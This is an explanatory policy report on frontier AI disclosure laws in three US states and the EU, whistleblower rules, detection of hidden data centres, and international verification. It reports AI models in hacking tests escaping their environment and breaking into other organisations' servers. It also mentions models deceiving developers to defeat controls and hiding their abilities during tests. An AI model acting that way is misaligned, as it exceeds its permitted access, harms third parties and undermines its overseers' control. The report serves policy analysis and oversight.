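The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, gives the auditor the unredacted documents but lets the company require on-site reading and restrict note-taking. State officials receive a redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. The auditor judges whether the company published what it had to and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

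### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training content, the subject on which companies disclosed least to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

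A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, but they must show in another way that they comply. Europeans should therefore learn more about training data than Californians do under SB 53, but may learn less about safety.

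| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
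| Published | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit | Summary of training content; safety summaries where necessary |
| May be withheld | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security | As California | As California | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | As New York | Covers risks from development, but the scope before release is disputed |
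| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### When a model breaks into another organisation

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a closed environment. The model finds a way onto the internet, enters a software company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few hundred thousand dollars.

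California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these three happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might argue that the escape fits this category, but a model can find a security flaw in a network without deceiving anyone.

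The developer therefore probably does not have to file an incident report with California. State officials reached the same conclusion about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so their 72-hour deadlines would not start either. The states might learn of the break-in later from a summary of internal-use risks, if the company treated the test as internal use and assessed the danger as potentially catastrophic.

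In Europe, whether a developer must report a theft of files depends partly on the code of practice. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, so a small theft may not qualify. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them after learning that their model was involved. The AI Office would keep the report confidential, and the developer could argue that it did not have to report the theft because the model was still in testing.

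None of these laws requires anyone to tell the public about the break-in, or requires the developer to tell the software company. Data-protection law may require the victim to notify people whose personal details leaked, but only if the victim notices the break-in. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it itself, days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own tests. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, because the deadline runs from the developer's discovery and Anthropic did not notice for months.

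The public learned of these incidents because the companies chose to announce them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap in the law's coverage a mistake. OpenAI, which earlier opposed SB 53, has also asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's statement, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, does not mention notifying victims or the public.

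### The European inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the European Commission about the July incidents before announcing them, an official says in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission asked both companies for more details in October. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the small French technology site KultureGeek, reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected European companies and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments.

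On December 4, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but might delay the decision until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

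If it does, the companies will probably argue that the Act did not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models broke out during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for trials that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to stay inside a simulation.

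The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggested that officials could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion is also a poor defence for any model that customers could already use at the time.

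The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for these events because the models broke in before August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. If their reading of the research exclusion also prevailed, a developer could have a similar accident with an unreleased model next year and not have to report it to the Commission.

### Military and national-security uses

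The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a general-purpose model with civilian customers is still covered. Suppose a French developer sells the same model to hospitals and to the army. The developer must still publish a summary of the model's training content, test the model and report serious incidents. But if the army builds a targeting system on the model, the Act doesn't apply to that system. Regulators could therefore know a lot about the civilian model without knowing how the military version behaves. If the army later lends the system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations,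 the Act begins to apply to it.

The American state laws also allow for federal secrecy. All three exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to reveal an accident that SB 53 required it to report, the contract would take precedence.

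### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Disclosure laws rely on companies to describe themselves honestly. If a company lies or leaves something out, an employee may be the only person able to correct the disclosure.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had promised this. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause allowing it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Until Vox's report, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaints or because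 she had signed.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them involved no illegal conduct. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels failed.

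SB 53 meets part of this request. It protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

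The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that a model hides its abilities during tests may have no protection if the company has done nothing illegal. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a violation of any law, including SB 53. Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes to a newspaper.

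Illinois has similar rules, but New York's act has none. European law offers more protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. They may go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or if the authorities fail to act in time.

A federal bill would cover more people than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities or a serious danger to the public, and companies could not make them waive this protection. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027.

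### Employees with security clearances

People who work on classified AI have fewer ways to report wrongdoing, because giving secret information to a reporter can be a crime even if it exposes misconduct. An intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The employee can approach the committees directly, but only after telling the inspector general and following instructions on how to contact them securely. Separate rules protect employees of defence contractors who report dangers or violations to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials.

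This route can fail if senior officials object. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on legal advice. The committees could demand it only because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in 2020 and more than a dozen others, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

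An AI engineer might also struggle to explain why her concern is urgent. A targeting model that errs slightly more often than its developer promised does not clearly break any rule, and the people who receive her complaint may lack the expertise to judge it.

### Objections to the disclosure laws

Critics can fairly say that some of the required paperwork contains little information. A developer satisfies part of SB 53 by listing its web address and the languages its model supports. It also writes the framework it has to follow. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes and explains the change.

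Even so, outsiders can check whether a developer follows a framework that binds it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised unusual cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case, so nobody yet knows how strictly California will interpret these frameworks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher whose work influenced the law, told CalMatters that its effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

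New York is adding resources for enforcement. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

Companies also worry that disclosure will help their rivals. The published documents pose little danger of this, because they describe procedures more than training methods and companies can redact them. The confidential reports are a better reason for concern, because an office that collects risk summaries from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies, and more copies would give them more places to attack. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange such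 reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would spare small states from building their own systems, but a single breach could then expose reports from several companies.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker than it was in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one structure. A company that prepares every incident report within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline, and it can publish one framework for all three states. It still has to register twice and pay for an audit. Those costs are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though they would grow if other states wrote different definitions.

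The Trump administration prefers a single federal law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with that aim. There is a good argument for federal rules, since a catastrophic accident would cross state borders and federal officials are better placed to handle national security secrets. But a federal law that overrode state laws without requiring companies to report would leave American officials with only the information companies chose to share.

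Congress had not passed such a law by early December, and California is preparing to go further. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations for new legislation on November 18, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state. All three states have said they can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, but Illinois will do so only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

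## Detecting and verifying undisclosed AI projects

Disclosure laws do not reveal projects that foreign governments hide or companies never declare. Outsiders can still find many large data centres, but they usually need the owner's cooperation to learn what the chips are doing. Researchers are therefore designing ways for a government or company to prove, without handing over its models, that it is keeping an agreement.

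### Finding data centres

The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 of the largest American sites, and the database has since grown to at least 96 records, still mostly in the United States. The firm SemiAnalysis does similar work but sells the results to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

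Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers begin with news reports, company announcements and building permits, then search satellite images for the site. They look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories seldom have together. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found newly cleared land there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. Diesel generators pollute, so the owner usually needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity.

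The researchers can then estimate how much power the computers use from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat that has to be removed. They count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from the size and number of its fans, and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit gave almost the same figure.

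Epoch AI believes that about 80% of its estimates of computing power draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has made larger mistakes while producing them. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

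On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts.

Sales records cover more of the world's chips but show less about where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an earlier Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were attributed to China, and 3.4 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research would leave about a million chips unexplained, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably much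 smaller, since reaching that limit would require one owner to collect all the missing chips. Ownership records can also mislead, as Chinese military tenders for restricted Nvidia chips suggest.

### What 140 megawatts can and cannot tell an observer

Suppose someone installs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers, networking and cooling is included, so the site draws

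100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140,000 kilowatts, or 140 megawatts.

A 140-megawatt site would use slightly less power than one building at Abilene. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the site would need as much electricity as the homes in a city of nearly 300,000 people, or about a seventh of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The electricity company would certainly notice. Newer chips draw more power each, so the site would hold fewer of them, but they would do more work in total.

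An observer can also estimate how quickly the site could train a model. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision often used for training. If the chips average 40% of that, the whole site performs about 8 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, it reaches 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 15 days.

However, chips that can train a model can also answer chatbot users' questions or run a model for an army, so the site may not be training anything. Thermal images from a drone can help show that a data centre is operating, but not what it is computing. The user may also be unknown, because AI companies rent much of their computing power, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

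### Why better algorithms make projects harder to find

Small data centres are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Much smaller sites use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets. They also far outnumber larger ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

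This was a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better, but the owners in the study were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were trying to hide it, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Better training methods make undisclosed projects harder to detect each year. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, as in Stix and colleagues' example, a model that needs a 140-megawatt site today would need 47 megawatts in a year, 16 in two years and about 5 in three, which is below the size at which the satellite test worked. At their faster, AI-assisted rate, it would need less than 2 megawatts in two years. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed further.

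The leading companies will probably remain visible, because they use such savings to train better models in larger buildings. The method fails first for older abilities that may still be dangerous, such as those that a frontier model had three years earlier. Rules would have to cover smaller training runs as these abilities come to require less computation. Four of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 100,000-chip site would reach the lowest of these limits in under four hours.

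### Checking by agreement

A government that agreed to limits on AI would want evidence that its rivals were keeping to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four tasks: checking that declared models were produced as claimed, that these models have the required properties, that all computing at known data centres is accounted for, and that no large data centres are hidden. Satellites help mainly with finding hidden data centres.

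Computing power can be counted, so inspectors could audit it much like money. If the 100,000-chip site ran for 90 days but its declared work explained only 70, the 20 unexplained days would be more than enough for a secret training run of 10^26 operations.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another.

| Source of evidence | How it would help | State of development |
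|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Some features are on sale; their use for verification has unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Pilot system under construction |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements reveal work that nobody declared | Laboratory experiments |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Possible now |
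| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Possible now |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for secret sites and projects | In use for other kinds of arms control |

Cheats will probably be able to get round technical methods of detection until there has been substantial further research. Methods that rely on people need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government can also punish its citizens for talking to foreign inspectors.

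*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace verification devices that do not exist yet. An inspector on site can count chips and see that some are switched off. But she may also see things the owner wants to protect, and a government that fears spying may refuse to let her in.

### Proving a claim without revealing the model

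Some proposals try to remove the need for that access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes placing taps on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, which are short codes derived from that information. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.

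The inspector can later choose some records at random, as described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. The owner enters the original data into a sealed computer, which recomputes the codes to check that nobody has changed the data. It can then rerun the work to see whether the declared model gives the same result. The computer releases an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as "matches" or "does not match". The inspector has to trust the answer, and the owner has to trust that nothing else gets out, so the design repeats calculations on separate machines and compares the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that random sampling keeps the cost low.

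A small sample can be enough to detect false records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of the records false and 300 checked, the chance is about 95%. This assumes that every false record the inspector picks fails the check, which engineers still have to demonstrate.

Work on verification systems has started on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds dozens of chips at most, whereas an agreement would have to cover sites with hundreds of thousands.

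Cryptography could eventually replace the sealed computer. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to certify a trained model. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights without showing them. The auditor chooses test passages only after this commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then runs the model on the passages and proves its score.

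Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, about the size of GPT-2, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check each proof in less than half a second. These times cover only some of the model's operations, on passages of 512 tokens, and frontier models are far larger. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the developer has another one. Liang and colleagues consider proving a whole training run for a large model prohibitively expensive.

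### Recognising training from electricity use

Chips draw power in different patterns for different work, so a meter can sometimes distinguish training a model from serving its users. The meter has no access to the weights or the data, which makes it easier for an owner to accept. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 1,610 five-second recordings from an H200 that ran 17 open models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. In 680 of the recordings, the researchers had tried to fool the detector. A later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), recorded training on a chip that was supposedly only serving users.

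*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) gives the clearest estimate of how often detection succeeds. Its detector checks power readings continuously, using a statistical test that does not produce more false alarms when the readings are checked more often. It caught most disguised training runs within a day, including about 86% of those that used the best disguise the study found. That disguise also required 93% more computing power to produce an equally good model, and a developer who uses nearly twice as many chips, or runs them for nearly twice as long, is easier to catch in other ways. But these are research results, and an inspection agency would face many kinds of chip and owners who had studied its detector.

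### How much could stay hidden

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to jointly control AI development, including chip production. They locate the existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, says its forecasters expect the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips.

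The forecasters also estimated how much AI computing power China could keep back if it began preparing a year before the agreement. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's projected total, assuming that American officials did their job well and never got unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, 15 times the size of the site in the example above.

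Whether such a project would be dangerous depends on how quickly everyone else is moving. According to Alexander, the forecasters calculated that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, partly because the agreement would also leave it fewer new methods to copy. This is the least certain part of the plan. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

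New chips would be easier to control than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could in principle track every new chip to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside the legal and political obstacles, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

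### What carries over from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than six decades, and researchers often treat it as a model for AI verification. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools one by one with possible AI equivalents. Several transfer well: countries' declarations of their sites and materials, visits by inspectors, and the cameras and seals that monitor sites between visits.

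The IAEA has learned to inspect factories without exposing their secrets. In the early 1980s, companies that enriched uranium feared that inspectors would learn how their centrifuges worked. They eventually agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that limited what inspectors could see and do. Data centre inspections could follow similar rules, with some racks covered and only agreed measurements allowed.

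Throughout the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government secretly worked on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA gained wider powers in 1997 as a result. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* says that inspectors today can verify declared weapons stocks with high confidence, but that undeclared stocks may exist. AI inspectors would likewise be able to verify declared projects without being able to rule out undeclared ones.

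In other respects, AI projects are harder to detect and verify than nuclear ones. A thief can copy a stolen model to many places within an hour, which is impossible with plutonium. Uranium enriched to 90% is almost certainly for a weapon or a naval reactor, but inspectors can't tell from a chip what its owner intends to do with it. They can also collect particles left by nuclear work on a piece of cloth, while a finished training run may leave only files that the owner controls. Finally, the IAEA has for decades used eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country could make a bomb, whereas an AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limit.

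The politics of inspecting AI projects are also less promising than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the United States and China never made that promise. A closer precedent is New START, which let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in 2026.

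### What governments have agreed to tell each other

No government has yet accepted inspections of its AI projects. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that asked its supporters to publish "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. It is not legally binding, and each government decides what information is appropriate.

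In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report, noted that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement did not require either country to show how its nuclear command system worked.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further in Washington in September 2026, setting up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue as a place to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The fact sheet mentions no duty to report an accident, and neither government's summary explained what would count as one. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year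 ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A communication channel between governments can be useful if both sides choose to use it. A Chinese official who saw an AI agent attacking a hospital's computers could ask whether it had escaped from an American test, and an honest answer might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a firmer commitment in 1988, when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch. A similar agreement for AI might require countries to give notice of very large training runs without revealing how they worked. Countries could then check the notices against satellite images, and would have less reason to race against projects that did not exist.

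Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and did not report him mentioning military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Without that explanation, even an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender's suggestions, could arguably count as involved in the decision.

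Two days later, countries at a UN weapons conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop international rules on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they settled on "develop". The conference works by consensus, so one country can block the result, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The decision does not yet require anyone to disclose a weapon, a test result or an error rate.

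Compliance with even a binding treaty would be difficult to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warns that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. An inspector can visit a data centre repeatedly, but an army will not readily let a rival examine the software in its drones. A software update could also remove a drone's need for an operator's approval without changing how the drone looks.
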